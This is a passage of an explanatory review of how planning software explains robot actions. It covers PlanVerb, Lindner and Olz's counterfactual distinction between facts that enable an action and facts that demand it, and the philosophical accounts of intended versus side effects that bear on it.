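*PlanVerb* (Canal, Krivić and colleagues, 2022) presents the fullest version of the method, a program that turns plans into English. The program works for any domain, as long as someone has tagged each action with a verb and the other parts of a sentence. The user chooses how much detail to include and one of five levels of explanation, each adding to the one before.

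| Level | What the text contains |
|---|---|
| E1 | the actions in order, with no explanation |
| E2 | also joins an action to a later one when it and every action in between have links to that later one |
| E3 | also mentions links to actions further on, if those actions achieve a goal |
| E4 | also states the goals that actions achieve |
| E5 | also mentions all the remaining links to later actions |

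ServeCoke comes directly before RefillFridge and has a link to it, so the two would already be joined at E2.

In Canal and colleagues' examples, two robots work in an office and one narrates. In one sentence at level E4, the other robot, Tomo, travels to the kitchen counter "so Tomo can leave the paper at the kitchen counter", which achieves the goal of the paper being there. In another, Tomo moves to an office entrance, "which will allow Tomo to grasp the post1" (a piece of mail) so that it can later leave the mail on a desk.

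PlanVerb picks these connecting phrases at random from a fixed list. "Which will allow" states what an action makes possible, while "so Tomo can" sounds more like a purpose. Whether an explanation is factual or intentional can therefore depend on chance.

Users can also ask about a single action, in which case PlanVerb mentions all of its links to later actions. In one sample answer, a robot is going to the kitchen so that it can later check the kitchen, find one person, locate another, "and move from the kitchen to the desk". Unless the kitchen is on the way to the desk, giving that last purpose is the same mistake as saying the coke is served to empty the fridge. The robot has to leave the kitchen because it went there, but the answer lists leaving as a reason for going.

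Canal and colleagues tested PlanVerb in an online survey of 42 people, more than half of whom were unfamiliar with task planning. Each participant read two descriptions of the same office plan, and two groups saw them in opposite orders. One listed every step at level E1, and the other summarised the plan and gave justifications at level E4. Participants answered multiple-choice questions about why particular actions were in the plan.

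With justifications, over 80% of participants answered correctly, compared with about half without them. On the best question, 41 of the 42 answered correctly with justifications. On each question, between 20% and 40% said they didn't know with the plain list, compared with at most one person with the justified text. Participants were also more confident with justifications, at 5.67 out of 7 compared with 4.11 without them.

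These large differences are good evidence that people understand a plan better when its description includes reasons. But the survey compared justified text with unjustified text, not purpose wording with factual wording. Only the justified text was a summary, which may account for some of the difference. The survey also wasn't designed to detect misleading reasons. Someone who read that the robot served the coke to refill the fridge could repeat that reason accurately and still misunderstand the robot.

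### Serving the coke to empty the fridge

Lindner and Olz identify four ways in which explanations from causal links go wrong. Their first example is a robot that serves coke. An explanation in PlanVerb's style would be that the robot serves the coke so that it can later refill the fridge and achieve the goal of having coke in it. They trace the mistake to the assumption that the robot intends every effect that a later action needs. Some of these effects only create work for later actions. Lindner and Olz call them demanders and think they are very common. For example, a robot that has to keep doors shut creates a demander each time it opens a door.

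An obvious repair would be to prefer links that end at the goal. ServeCoke has such a link for "coke served", so the program could give that as the purpose and ignore the empty fridge. Lindner and Olz show that this doesn't work in general. Suppose the goal is for the robot to get paid, instead of for the coke to be served, and a new action, GettingPaid, requires that the robot has served the coke. ServeCoke now has these outgoing links:

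- (ServeCoke, cokeServed, GettingPaid)
- (ServeCoke, ¬cokeInFridge, RefillFridge)

Neither link ends at the goal, but both lead to an action that achieves a goal fact. A person can easily tell that the robot served the coke to get paid and not to refill the fridge, because the person knows that the fridge would not have needed refilling if the robot had left the coke alone. The links don't contain that information.

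For a program that has only links, Lindner and Olz suggest giving up intentional language. The robot would state only that serving the coke empties the fridge, that the empty fridge makes refilling possible, and that refilling puts coke back in it. They concede that the robot may then seem less like a competent agent with intentions. They prefer to say that the empty fridge *requires* refilling, but a program can write this only if it can recognise demanders.

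### Coffee with a glass of water

In another of Lindner and Olz's examples, someone orders coffee with water. The goal consists of three facts: "drink served", "coffee served" and "water served". ServeCoffee achieves "drink served" and "coffee served", while ServeWater achieves "drink served" and "water served". The robot can perform these actions in either order, and nothing in the planning problem favours one order over the other.

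This is a case of overdetermination, in which two or more actions each bring about the same needed fact. By definition, both actions have a causal link to the goal for "drink served". But the extraction procedure stops at the nearest action that produces the fact, so it records only the link from the last one.

| Order of serving | Nearest producer of "drink served" | Stated purpose |
|---|---|---|
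| coffee, then water | ServeWater | The robot served the water in order to have served a drink. |
| water, then coffee | ServeCoffee | The robot served the coffee in order to have served a drink. |

Both rows have the same request and goal, but swapping the order changes the stated purpose. Choosing the earliest producer instead would only reverse the two sentences. "Drink served" didn't lead the planner to select either action. If we deleted it from the goal, the planner would still return both, because one is necessary for the coffee and the other for the water.

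Lindner and Olz think a good answer needs knowledge from outside the plan, such as the fact that coffee is the main drink and the water accompanies it. Their factual rewording is "Both serving coffee and serving water result in having served a drink." A guest who asks about the water wouldn't learn from this version why the robot brought it as well as the coffee, a drawback Lindner and Olz don't mention.

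Farrell and Ware ran into a similar problem with programs that write stories, where every character should have a believable reason for acting. Their character Jessica earns $100 for each landscape she paints and wants a television that costs $300. If she paints ten landscapes before buying it, a program that links all ten to the purchase would explain the last seven as work towards a television she could already afford. One of their rules therefore skips an action if the fact needed later was already true before that action. Applied to the coffee and water, this rule would assign the purpose to whichever drink the robot served first, so the purpose would still depend on the order.

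They also asked people to judge why Jessica painted each picture: to buy the television, to pay her bills, both or neither. They recruited 78 people online and kept the 20 who passed their quality checks, one of which removed anyone whose answers about a simpler story didn't match its causal links. Even the people who passed often disagreed about the purpose of a painting. Their Krippendorff's alpha was 0.283, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. Money is a harder case than coffee, because several payments add up to one purchase, but the study suggests that overdetermined actions may not always have a single correct purpose for a program to find.

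### An apology with no link behind it

The standard approach can also miss an explanation that everyone would accept. In Lindner and Olz's example, a robot passes close to a person. This action, ClosePassby, gets the robot to its destination but also violates a norm about personal space. The goal rules out violations that the robot hasn't made up for, so the planner adds SaySorry, which removes the violation. SaySorry has no preconditions, since a robot can apologise even when it has done nothing wrong.

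If someone asks why the robot said sorry, the natural answer is that it passed by too closely. But the procedure links two actions only when one produces a fact that the other requires, and SaySorry doesn't require anything. The procedure links both ClosePassby and SaySorry to the goal but finds no link between them, so factual wording can't supply the natural answer either.

The modeller could add the missing link by making the violation a precondition of SaySorry. But under the standard approach, the explanation would then be that the robot passed close by in order to commit a violation, which enabled it to apologise.

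The coke robot has the same problem in reverse. If the fridge had room for more cans, RefillFridge wouldn't need it to be empty, and the link from ServeCoke to RefillFridge would disappear. The robot would no longer claim to have served the coke in order to refill the fridge, but it also couldn't explain that it had to refill the fridge because it had served the coke, which would still be true. Lindner and Olz would find the connection by asking whether the later action would have been necessary if the earlier one hadn't had that effect.

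### Leaving out the middle of a chain

Most listeners don't want to hear every step of a long plan, so an explanation might shorten a chain of links. For example, someone turns on a coffee machine so that it is running, which lets them press a button to get coffee. It seems fine to say that they turned on the machine in order to have coffee. The general rule would be to infer (A, y, C) from (A, x, B) and (B, y, C).

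Lindner and Olz apply this rule to the coke robot. From (ServeCoke, ¬cokeInFridge, RefillFridge) and (RefillFridge, cokeInFridge, Goal), it gives (ServeCoke, cokeInFridge, Goal), meaning that serving coke achieves there being coke in the fridge. This is false whether or not the robot has purposes, and it would still be false with "results in" instead of "achieves", because serving the coke has the opposite effect.

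The inferred triple doesn't meet the definition of a causal link, because y isn't an effect of A. The coffee machine example doesn't meet it either, because turning the machine on isn't enough to produce coffee. The shortened explanation is still acceptable there, because there would have been no coffee if nobody had turned the machine on. By contrast, there would have been coke in the fridge even if the robot had never served any.

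According to Lindner and Olz, all three earlier systems assume that links chain together in this way. This seems slightly unfair to Seegebarth and colleagues, whose rule concludes that ServeCoke is necessary, not that it puts coke in the fridge. Their full proof includes the refilling, so the false statement appears only if someone removes the middle of the proof. They did consider leaving out steps that might confuse a user, and acknowledged that this would destroy the explanation's correctness, but thought the user might be able to fill the gap. Lindner and Olz don't solve the problem of shortening chains either.

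Chaining can cause errors even in programs that never mention purposes. Collins's *Argumentation for Evaluative Explanations of PDDL Plans* uses the causal structure of a plan to help a warehouse supervisor decide whether to rescue a faulty robot. One of two robots fails to pick up a package. The program follows the dependencies forward and reports that the fault affects only one of the four deliveries, which is what the supervisor needs to know.

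But if ServeCoke failed, the same program would report that the failure affects the goal of having coke in the fridge, because the dependencies run from ServeCoke to RefillFridge and from there to that goal. But the goal would already be met, since the original coke would still be in the fridge.

### Are bare facts any safer?

Factual wording does remove the false claims about purpose in the coke and coffee examples. However, a program that states only facts still has to decide which facts to state. If a guest asks why the robot served the coke, it could give either of these answers:

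> Serving the coke results in coke being served.

> Serving the coke results in there being no coke in the fridge.

Both are true, but a guest who hears only the answer about the fridge will probably conclude that the robot wanted to empty it, as they would if the robot had said "in order to".

The philosopher Paul Grice explained this kind of inference in "Logic and Conversation" (1975). Listeners normally assume that a speaker is trying to be helpful and relevant, and they interpret remarks accordingly. In one example, a driver has run out of petrol and a passer-by mentions a garage round the corner. The passer-by hasn't said that the garage is open, but the remark would be pointless if they thought it was closed, so the driver infers that it is probably open. Similarly, someone who asks "why?" is asking for a reason, so if the reply describes an effect, the easiest way to make it relevant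 is to take the effect as the reason.

One of PlanVerb's sample answers relies on this. When a user asks why the robot grasped the paper, PlanVerb replies that doing so "will allow me to later place the paper at the office shelf". The answer contains only "allow", but anyone would understand that the robot took the paper to put it on the shelf. That inference is correct here, but the same wording could lead a listener to a false belief about the coke.

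Grice was writing about people, and his explanation depends on the listener treating the speaker as someone who chose what to say. An engineer reading a printed list of effects has no reason to treat any of them as the robot's purpose. A guest who asks the robot a question and hears it answer aloud is more likely to do so, though experiments are needed to establish how people interpret robots.

The program could try to avoid the problem by mentioning every effect. For the coke robot this would probably work, because a guest who hears about both the drink and the empty fridge knows which a host would want. It would work less well for someone unfamiliar with the task, who couldn't tell which effect mattered. Mentioning every effect also makes answers long, and some participants in Canal and colleagues' survey already complained of too much information.

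A program that takes its facts from causal links doesn't mention every effect. When Lindner and Olz's TIAGo robot asks a human to open the lab door, the open door also lets noise into the office. No later action depends on the noise, and the goal is for the office to be quiet, so the noise has no causal link and the explanation would leave it out. Someone working in the office would hear a true explanation of why the robot wanted the door open, but it would omit the effect they cared about most.

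Misleading facts are also harder to challenge than false purposes. If the robot claims that it served the coke to empty the fridge, an engineer can show that it would have served the coke even if doing so left the fridge full. If the robot says only that serving the coke results in an empty fridge, the statement is true, and the engineer can object only to the choice of fact.

Grice pointed out that speakers can cancel what they seem to suggest. The robot could add "but that isn't why I served it" after mentioning the empty fridge. But to add this in the right places, the program would have to distinguish the effects the robot acted to achieve from side effects, and it was given factual wording because it couldn't do that.

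## How can software tell an effect that helps the plan from one that creates more work?

A person can imagine that there was still a coke in the fridge, and so tell that the empty fridge only made more work for the robot. Lindner and Olz propose that the program do the same by working out what would have happened if a fact had been different.

### Flip a fact and drop the action

They call a fact a *demander* of an action if it makes that action necessary. To find out whether a fact e is a demander of an action, the program:

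1. takes the state just before the action and replaces e with its opposite;
2. drops the action;
3. checks whether the rest of the plan, or some part of it in the same order, still reaches the goal.

If the goal can still be reached, the action was needed only because e was true, so e is a demander. In symbols, let the plan be A₀, …, Aₙ₋₁, let s_t be the state just before action A_t, and let s_t[¬e] be the same state with e flipped. Then

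DEMANDER(e, A_t) if and only if e ∈ s_t and some subsequence of A_{t+1}, …, A_{n−1} leads from s_t[¬e] to the goal.

A subsequence is what remains after deleting any number of actions, possibly none or all. The program has to consider subsequences because flipping one fact can make several later actions unnecessary or impossible.

An *enabler* is a precondition, a fact that makes an action possible. The empty fridge makes refilling both possible and necessary, so it is an enabler and a demander at once. A *proper enabler*, written ENABLER\*, is a precondition that isn't a demander. An action is the *producer* of a fact at some later point if it brings the fact about and no action in between undoes it. Lindner and Olz combine these roles into two kinds of link, which replace the causal link:

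- An *E-link* runs from one action to another when the first produces a proper enabler of the second.

- A *D-link* runs from one action to another when the first produces a demander of the second.

As before, a link can start at the initial state or end at the goal. A link to the goal is always an E-link, because flipping a goal fact at the end of the plan makes the goal false and no actions remain to repair it.

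For the coke robot, two facts at each of two steps give four tests.

| Action dropped | Fact flipped | Can the rest of the plan reach the goal? | Role of the original fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| ServeCoke | coke in the fridge becomes no coke in the fridge | no, the guest gets no drink | proper enabler |
| ServeCoke | coke not served becomes coke served | yes, the goal already holds | demander |
| RefillFridge | no coke in the fridge becomes coke in the fridge | yes, the goal already holds | demander |
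| RefillFridge | coke served becomes coke not served | no | none, since refilling doesn't require it |

Three of the plan's four causal links become E-links. The fourth, from ServeCoke to RefillFridge, becomes a D-link, so the program can now write that serving the coke results in an empty fridge, which *requires* refilling it. There is also a fifth link that was not among the causal links, because no coke has been served at the start and this requires serving one.

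The test also works for the variant in which the robot serves the coke to get paid, where the rule of preferring goal facts failed. If the coke hadn't been served, the robot couldn't get paid, so "coke served" is a proper enabler of GettingPaid. The empty fridge is still a demander of RefillFridge.

The definition of a demander doesn't involve preconditions, so it also covers the apology. Just before SaySorry, the robot has reached its destination and there is a violation. If the violation is flipped to false, both goal facts hold and the robot has nothing to apologise for, so the violation is a demander of SaySorry. ClosePassby produced the violation, so a D-link connects the two actions even though no causal link does. The program can then explain that passing close by results in a violation, which requires saying sorry.

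### The same chair, enabled or required

In another of Lindner and Olz's examples, a robot carries a chair from the office to the hallway. The only action, BringChairToHallway, requires the chair to be in the office. Afterwards the chair is in the hallway and no longer in the office.

Suppose the goal is to have the chair in the hallway. If the software flips "chair in the office" to false and drops the action of bringing the chair to the hallway, the chair is in neither place and the goal isn't reached. "Chair in the office" is therefore a proper enabler, and the robot explains that it *enables* bringing the chair to the hallway.

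If the goal is instead to have the chair out of the office, the same flip achieves it immediately. The chair's being in the office is therefore a demander, and the robot explains that the chair's being there *requires* bringing it to the hallway. The robot moves the same way in both cases, but its explanation correctly reflects whether someone wanted a chair in the hallway or wanted the chair out of the office.

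The distinction depends on the flipped state, in which the chair is in neither the office nor the hallway. That state makes sense if the chair could be in a third room. If the modeller had used a single variable for the chair's location, with "office" and "hallway" as its only values, flipping "office" would put the chair in the hallway, and the result would be "requires" for both goals.

### The lab door

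Lindner and Olz demonstrated the method on the TIAGo robot that has to get from the office to the lab and leave the office protected from noise. As noted earlier, the move as printed lacks the precondition that the door be open. With that precondition added, the definitions assign these roles:

| Fact | Where it comes from | Role |
|---|---|---|
| the door is closed | start | demands asking a human to open it |
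| the robot isn't in the lab | start | demands both asking a human to open the door and the move |
| the robot is in the office | start | enables the move |
| the door is open | asking a human to open it | enables the move |
| there is noise in the office | asking a human to open the door | demands asking a human to close it |
| the robot is in the lab | the move | fulfils the goal |
| the office is quiet | asking a human to close the door | fulfils the goal |

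Asking a human to open the door has one effect that helps the plan and another that creates more work, and the two kinds of link distinguish these effects. The robot can now explain that the noise, which causal links left out, requires someone to close the door, but only because the plan includes that remedy. If the goal didn't include quiet, the plan would end with the door open, and the noise would have no link of either kind.

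The robot explained each step as it carried it out. It talked while moving, and when it asked a human for something, it gave the explanation after the request. It first explained what made the step necessary and then what the step made possible. If the reason lay more than one step back, it added the word "earlier". The program took 120 milliseconds to compute and word all the links, and it has to do this only once, after planning.

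The test also assumes that, without the flip, dropping the action would put the goal out of reach. The missing precondition breaks that assumption. Suppose that, in the printed model, we flip "the office is quiet" just before the robot asks for the door to be opened, and drop the request. The robot can still move to the lab and ask a human to close the door, which reaches the goal. The definition therefore makes the quiet office a demander of opening the door, which is absurd, because the goal was reachable without the request even before the flip.

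Lindner and Olz avoid this by assuming that plans contain no superfluous actions, meaning that removing an action stops the plan from working. This assumption isn't quite enough if it covers only single actions. Suppose the robot takes a can off a shelf, later puts it back, and must finish with the can on the shelf. Removing either action breaks the plan, but removing both doesn't. Almost any unrelated fact, such as whether the lights are on, would then count as a demander of taking the can.

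Plans with unnecessary actions are common. Salerno, Fuentetaja and Seipp (2023), in *Eliminating Redundant Actions from Plans using Classical Planning*, examined 700 plans from planners that look for a workable plan, not necessarily the one with the lowest cost. They could lower the cost of 283 of them just by deleting actions. An explanation program could check for unnecessary actions by first running the test without flipping anything. If the rest of the plan still reaches the goal, no fact made the action necessary, and the program should report that the robot didn't need to do it.

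### Why the test can be slow

A program can quickly check whether a plan needs a particular action by deleting the action and simulating the rest. Checking whether a fact is a demander is harder because, after flipping the fact, the program may also have to delete some later actions, and it must search for which ones. If m actions remain, there are 2ᵐ subsequences to consider.

Lindner and Olz prove that the problem is NP-complete, which means that no known method is guaranteed to solve it quickly in every case. A "yes" answer is quick to check, however, because anyone given the right subsequence can simulate it and confirm that it reaches the goal.

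For the second part, they show that a fast demander test would also solve 3SAT, a standard hard problem. A 3SAT formula is a list of clauses such as "x₁ or not x₂ or x₃", and the question is whether some choice of true and false for the variables satisfies every clause. They turn a formula into a plan as follows:

- For each variable, one action sets it to true and another sets it to false. Each uses up a token, and there is only one token per variable.
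- A further action between the two restores the token, so the original plan can run both. Restoring tokens is possible only after the plan's first action, P.
- For each of the three alternatives in a clause, an action ticks off the clause if the variable has the right value.
- The goal is to have every clause ticked off and a fact p false. At the start p is true, and only P makes it false.

Is p a demander of P? If p is flipped and P dropped, the program can't restore any tokens, so it has to choose either true or false for each variable. The remaining actions can tick off every clause only if some choice satisfies the whole formula. The answer is therefore "yes" exactly when the formula has a solution. (Some extra bookkeeping facts, which P deletes and the other actions restore one by one, ensure that the original plan has no superfluous actions.)

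Search size is not a problem for short plans. At the first step of the lab-door plan, two actions remain, which makes four subsequences to search. At the first step of a 30-action plan, 29 actions remain, which makes about 537 million. Early steps take the most computation to explain, because the search shrinks as the plan proceeds and the last step leaves nothing to search.

Lindner and Olz expect the effort to grow exponentially with the length of the plan, but this may be too pessimistic for typical plans. Salerno and colleagues studied the closely related NP-complete problem of how to delete redundant actions from a plan so that the remaining plan has the lowest total action cost. They turned it into a new planning problem, in which a planner keeps or skips each action in turn. With up to 30 minutes per plan, their best version solved the problem for 689 of 700 plans, including some with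 more than 4,000 actions. A quick check helped, because it could often identify actions that had to stay. The check was much less useful in one domain, where it could find only five such actions in some plans of more than 2,000 actions. An explanation program would also have to solve a problem of this kind for many facts and steps, so these results are encouraging but don't settle how long it would take.

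A program can justify "requires" by finding one shorter plan that works, which it could show to the user, but to call something a proper enabler, it has to rule out every shorter plan. If it runs out of time before doing so, it can still report that a precondition makes the action possible, but not that this is all the precondition does.

### Does an enabler link justify "in order to"?

In their templates, Lindner and Olz keep to factual wording such as "enables" and "requires", although they could have gone back to purpose wording for the E-links after separating demanders from enablers.

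Reading E-links as purposes gives the right answers for the coke robot, though it may not work for every plan. The robot served the coke in order to have coke served, and refilled the fridge in order to have coke in it. Leaving out the D-link removes the false purpose.

But this doesn't work for the guest who ordered coffee with water. Serving the water produces "drink served", which is a goal fact and therefore a proper enabler of the goal. The E-link would allow the explanation "the robot served the water in order to have served a drink", just as the causal link did. Lindner and Olz acknowledge that their method doesn't solve overdetermination.

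A small change to the model can bring back the original mistake. Suppose the modeller adds a variable for whether there is space in the fridge. Serving the coke makes space, and refilling requires space instead of requiring that there be no coke. Flipping "space in the fridge" to false just before the refill leaves the fridge with no coke and no room for one, perhaps because someone has put a melon in it. The robot then can't reach the goal, so the space is a proper enabler of refilling. Reading this E-link as a purpose gives "the robot served the coke in order to make space in the fridge". That purpose is still wrong, although the robot behaves exactly as before and "makes space, which enables refilling" is still true.

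The demanders are a better guide in these examples. Before the robot serves anything, "no coffee served" demands serving the coffee, and later "no water served" demands serving the water. "No drink served" demands neither action, because if only that fact were changed, the guest would still be missing the coffee or the water. Similarly, the lack of space in the fridge doesn't demand serving the coke, since making space some other way wouldn't get the guest a drink.

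A program could therefore say "in order to achieve e" only when the absence of e had made the action necessary. Lindner and Olz don't propose this rule, and a few small examples are a weak test of it. The rule also wouldn't explain to the guest why the water came with the coffee.

### From plans to policies

When actions can turn out in more than one way, a fixed sequence of actions isn't enough, so planners return a *policy*, a rule that gives an action for each state the robot might reach. *Generalizing Action Justification and Causal Links to Policies* (Sreedharan, Muise and Kambhampati, 2023) extends causal links to policies.

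In one example, a planning assistant tells someone to order donuts before driving to work, which looks like a waste of time. The order may bring maple-glazed donuts, or strawberry ones with a coupon for a free milkshake. One security guard at the office accepts maple-glazed donuts as a bribe, while another accepts a strawberry donut with a cup of coffee. Either kind helps to bribe a guard, which gives access to the executive parking and its elevator.

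Deleting an action makes sense for a plan but not for a policy, because without the action the robot never reaches the states that the rest of the policy is meant for. Sreedharan and colleagues therefore keep two copies of every fact. One copy tracks the state according to the policy, and the other tracks whether the preconditions of later actions are actually satisfied. The action being tested changes only the first copy. If no run of the policy can then reach the goal, the action was required.

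To explain what the action contributes, the program looks for *landmarks*, which here means facts that every successful run needs as a precondition or as part of the goal. The first landmark that can't be reached without the action becomes the first link of the explanation. In the donut example, that landmark is the fact that the guard has been bribed.

Tests of the method covered 61 problems from five standard domains. In four of the domains, finding a link took less than five seconds on average. In the fifth, it took about three minutes, mostly because of a few very large problems. The share of required steps ranged from about 75% to 100%, so policies can contain unnecessary actions too.

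This method filters out side effects that no later action uses, but it wouldn't filter out the empty fridge, because refilling uses it. It also accepts only preconditions that require something to be true, so a modeller would have to replace "no coke in the fridge" with a new variable, much like the one for space. Sreedharan and colleagues hope to add Lindner and Olz's distinction between roles, but they don't yet have a version of the demander for policies.

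Other researchers have changed more than a single fact. *Counterfactual Scenarios for Automated Planning* (2025) looks for small changes to the planning problem, such as weakening an action's precondition, that would let a plan meet a user's requirements. For the coke robot, such a change might be a bigger fridge. *Reasoning about Actual Causes in Nondeterministic Domains* (2024) uses a model in which each outcome depends on both the agent's action and the environment's reaction to it.

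The demander test is a little hard to classify. Marfil and colleagues use Judea Pearl's ladder of causation, whose rungs from bottom to top are seeing, doing and imagining, and place Lindner and Olz's links on the middle rung. But they put the question "what if the state were different?" on the top rung, and the demander test uses that question at every step.

Lindner and Olz didn't run a user study, and Sreedharan and colleagues left a large one for later. Lindner and Olz also left open whether a robot should explain itself before, during or after an action, and whether it should start with what required the action or with what the action enables. They didn't settle whether a robot could explain a refill just by pointing at the empty space in the fridge.

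The closest recent experiment is reported in *How Humans Explain the Difference in the Quality of Plans* (Krarup, Coles and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave 20 people four planning tasks and asked why a plan became worse, or impossible, under an added constraint. In one task, a large truck couldn't take the short route because of a weight limit on a bridge. The researchers removed each participant's reason from the model and checked whether the difference between the plans disappeared. They found that people do explain such differences by citing conditions whose removal makes the difference disappear, which gives some support for explaining a step by what would have made it unnecessary. But the participants wrote explanations rather than interpreting a robot's, so the study didn't test whether a listener who hears "requires" instead of "enables" draws the right conclusion about the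 fridge.

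## Which effects of a plan are intended and which are side effects?

An effect can be useful to a robot's plan without being intended. Serving the coke makes space in the fridge, and refilling the fridge requires that space, but "the robot served the coke in order to make space" is false. To avoid such explanations, a program needs a definition of an intended effect that doesn't include every useful effect. Moral philosophers have long looked for such a definition, mostly using examples in which the question is whether someone's death was intended.

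### Intending and foreseeing

The doctrine of double effect depends on this distinction. It holds that causing a harm as a foreseen side effect of a good result is sometimes permissible, even when causing the same harm as a means to that result would not be (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Doctrine of Double Effect*).

The usual example compares two bomber pilots. One bombs a weapons factory, knowing that civilians nearby will die. The other bombs civilians to frighten the enemy into surrendering. Many people think only the raid on the factory could be justified, even if both raids shorten the war equally and kill the same number.

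Philosophers disagree about whether the doctrine of double effect is right. Markoč (2016), in *It's Not the Thought that Counts*, argues that intentions never by themselves make an action permissible or impermissible. Nye, in *Objective Double Effect and the Avoidance of Narcissism*, doubts the intuition that deaths are easier to justify as side effects. To him, driving over someone trapped on a road when that is the only way to reach five drowning people seems about as bad as using that person as a means. An explanation program needs only the distinction between intending and foreseeing, which Markoč accepts, because it doesn't have to decide what is permissible. For example, someone who goes for a run knows that it will be tiring, but doesn't normally intend to get tired.

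The best-known way to tell intended effects from side effects is the counterfactual test, in which we ask whether the agent would still act if the effect were not going to occur. The first pilot would still bomb the factory if the civilians were safe, so he doesn't intend their deaths. Markoč describes versions of the test in which we suppose that the effect unexpectedly fails to occur, and ask whether the agent's plan would have failed, whether the agent would have tried another way to bring the effect about, or whether the agent would have been disappointed.

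A planner can't be disappointed, but the other two questions still apply to it. If a new can dropped into place whenever someone took one, the planner would still return ServeCoke. The plan would not fail, and the robot would not look for another way to empty the fridge.

Markoč treats a positive answer as necessary but not sufficient for intending an effect. He borrows an example from the philosopher Frances Kamm, in which a host gives a party only because she knows her friends will feel indebted and help clean up. She wouldn't give the party without their help, but she isn't giving it in order to have them clean. Similarly, the coke robot would not serve the coke if nobody had a spare can, because no plan would reach the goal. It serves the coke only because it can refill the fridge, but not in order to refill it.

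### Describing a harm until it disappears

Critics of the counterfactual test object that the second pilot might be delighted if the civilians miraculously survived and the enemy surrendered anyway, so the test seems to show that he never intended to kill them. Markoč replies that this depends on the pilot's exact intention. He may have intended to kill the civilians, to frighten the enemy without harming anyone, or to drop the bombs without caring who died. The test gives the right answer in each case.

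This saves the test but creates a problem for the doctrine. Almost anyone who uses a harm as a means can describe the intention narrowly enough to leave the harm out. For example, suppose a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone pushes a large man off a footbridge into its path. The person who pushes him could claim to intend only that the man's body stop the trolley. As Nye observes, the collision saves the five, and the man's death a moment later contributes nothing. The philosopher Philippa Foot thought such descriptions were "too close" to killing to make a moral difference. The problem of closeness is to explain what "too close" means.

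One reply is that what the agent intends includes the harm. William FitzPatrick argues that being hit by a trolley at full speed constitutes being killed, given the laws of physics and normal conditions, so anyone who knowingly intends the collision intends the death. Nye objects that the man might die hours later in hospital, which makes the death a separate event. Markoč objects that the same reasoning would count too many deaths as intended. In the ordinary trolley problem, someone diverts the trolley onto a side track where one person is trapped. This also kills him under normal conditions, but defenders of the doctrine want to call his death a side effect.

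Warren Quinn instead changed the doctrine so that intending to involve someone in a plan in a way that in fact harms them is as hard to justify as intending the harm. This covers the man on the bridge, whose body the plan uses, but not the person on the side track, whose presence does not help save the five. Nye finds this promising. Markoč thinks it begs the question, because a person who may refuse to serve someone else's goal should be able to refuse both when he would die as a means and when he would die as a side effect.

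Chappell (2013), in *What have I done?*, looks for the answer in our ordinary shared understanding of what counts as doing an action, rather than in probability or a theory of closeness. On this approach, nobody who throws a man under a trolley can claim to have merely moved his body. This seems to match how people talk. However, someone would have to write that shared understanding down for a program to use it, and Markoč objects to a similar appeal to the "plain man" on the grounds that different people at different times find different things inconceivable.

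The coke robot has a harmless version of this problem. "There is space in the fridge" and "there is no coke in the fridge" describe nearly the same situation, but the software may treat them as separate facts with different roles.

### Harm as a means in a plan

Felix Lindner worked on this question before he and Olz wrote about explanations. *Moral Permissibility of Action Plans* (Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel, 2019) defines when a plan uses a fact as a means. Suppose m is an effect of one or more actions in the plan, and g is a goal fact that holds at the end. Then m is a means to g if deleting m from the effects of some of those actions would leave g false at the end. If the deletion stops a later action from running, the program skips that action and continues with the rest of the plan.

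The definition covers every selection of actions because two actions can have the same effect. In one of Lindner and colleagues' examples, someone switches on a lamp and lights a candle to make an object visible. The object stays visible if the light is deleted from only one of them, so the program must also try deleting it from both. But deleting every occurrence isn't always enough. If a plan presses a toggle switch twice, deleting both presses leaves the lamp in the same final state, while deleting one changes it.

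The definition depends only on how the effects in the plan are related, not on anyone's state of mind. This is convenient because a planner has no private intentions to consult. Nye defends a similar reading of double effect, in which the moral question is whether some people benefit at the expense of others, whatever the agent had in mind.

Lindner and colleagues don't discuss the coke robot, but their definition correctly implies that the empty fridge is not a means to anything. If we delete "no coke in the fridge" from the effects of ServeCoke, the fridge stays full. RefillFridge can't run, so the program skips it, and both goal facts still hold at the end. If the model has a separate variable for space, however, deleting "space in the fridge" leaves a fridge with neither coke nor room for any. The refill then fails, so the space counts as a means.

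They use the definition to formalise six ethical principles. The modeller gives each action and fact a number, which is negative if the action or fact is morally bad. The table includes the principles' verdicts on pulling a lever to divert the trolley and on pushing the man off the bridge.

| Principle | A plan is permissible if | Pull the lever | Push the man | Difficulty of checking a plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
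| Deontological | no action in it is bad in itself | yes | no | polynomial time |
| Utilitarian | no reachable final state is better | yes | yes | PSPACE-complete |
| Do no harm | leaving out actions would not have prevented any harm that holds at the end | no | no | co-NP-complete |
| Asimovian | no other plan would have prevented any such harm | no | no | PSPACE-complete |
| Do no instrumental harm | no harm that holds at the end is a means to a goal | yes | no | co-NP-complete |
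| Double effect | it meets the five conditions below | yes | no | co-NP-complete |

The double-effect principle permits a plan only if none of its actions is bad in itself, at least one goal fact is good and none is bad, no harm is used as a means, and the final state is good overall.

A program can check the deontological principle by reading the plan once. Checking a PSPACE-complete principle is as hard as planning itself, because the program may have to search through everything the robot could have done. The co-NP-complete principles are hard to check for the same reason as the demander test. One counterexample shows that a plan is impermissible, but showing that it is permissible may require ruling out every combination of deletions.

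Whether the pushed man's death counts as a means of saving the five depends on how the modeller chooses the variables, so the problem of closeness remains. In Lindner and colleagues' model, the man is either on the bridge or dead on the track. Deleting "dead on the track" leaves him on the bridge and the trolley kills the five, so his death counts as a means. If the model instead had one variable for where the man is and another for whether he is alive, deleting his death would leave a living man on the track. The trolley would still stop, so his death would not count as a means. The double-effect principle would still forbid the push, but only because the modeller had marked pushing as bad in itself.

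The rules about harm also apply only to facts that hold when the plan ends. Even if the modeller marked an empty fridge as harmful, two minutes without coke would not count as harm unless the model also had a fact that became true when the fridge was first empty and stayed true.

### What would make another action as good?

*Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018) defines intention for an agent that has preferences as well as goals. The agent assigns a number, called a utility, to each possible outcome and chooses the action with the highest expected utility. Roughly, the agent intends to affect something if it would not have taken the action had the action made no difference to that thing.

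This rough version fails when an agent has two reasons that are each sufficient for acting. In one of their examples, Louis plants a bomb because his cousin Rufus is having lunch with Sibella and he would gain equally from either death. He would still plant it if either one of them were certain to survive, so neither death seems to be intended when each is considered alone.

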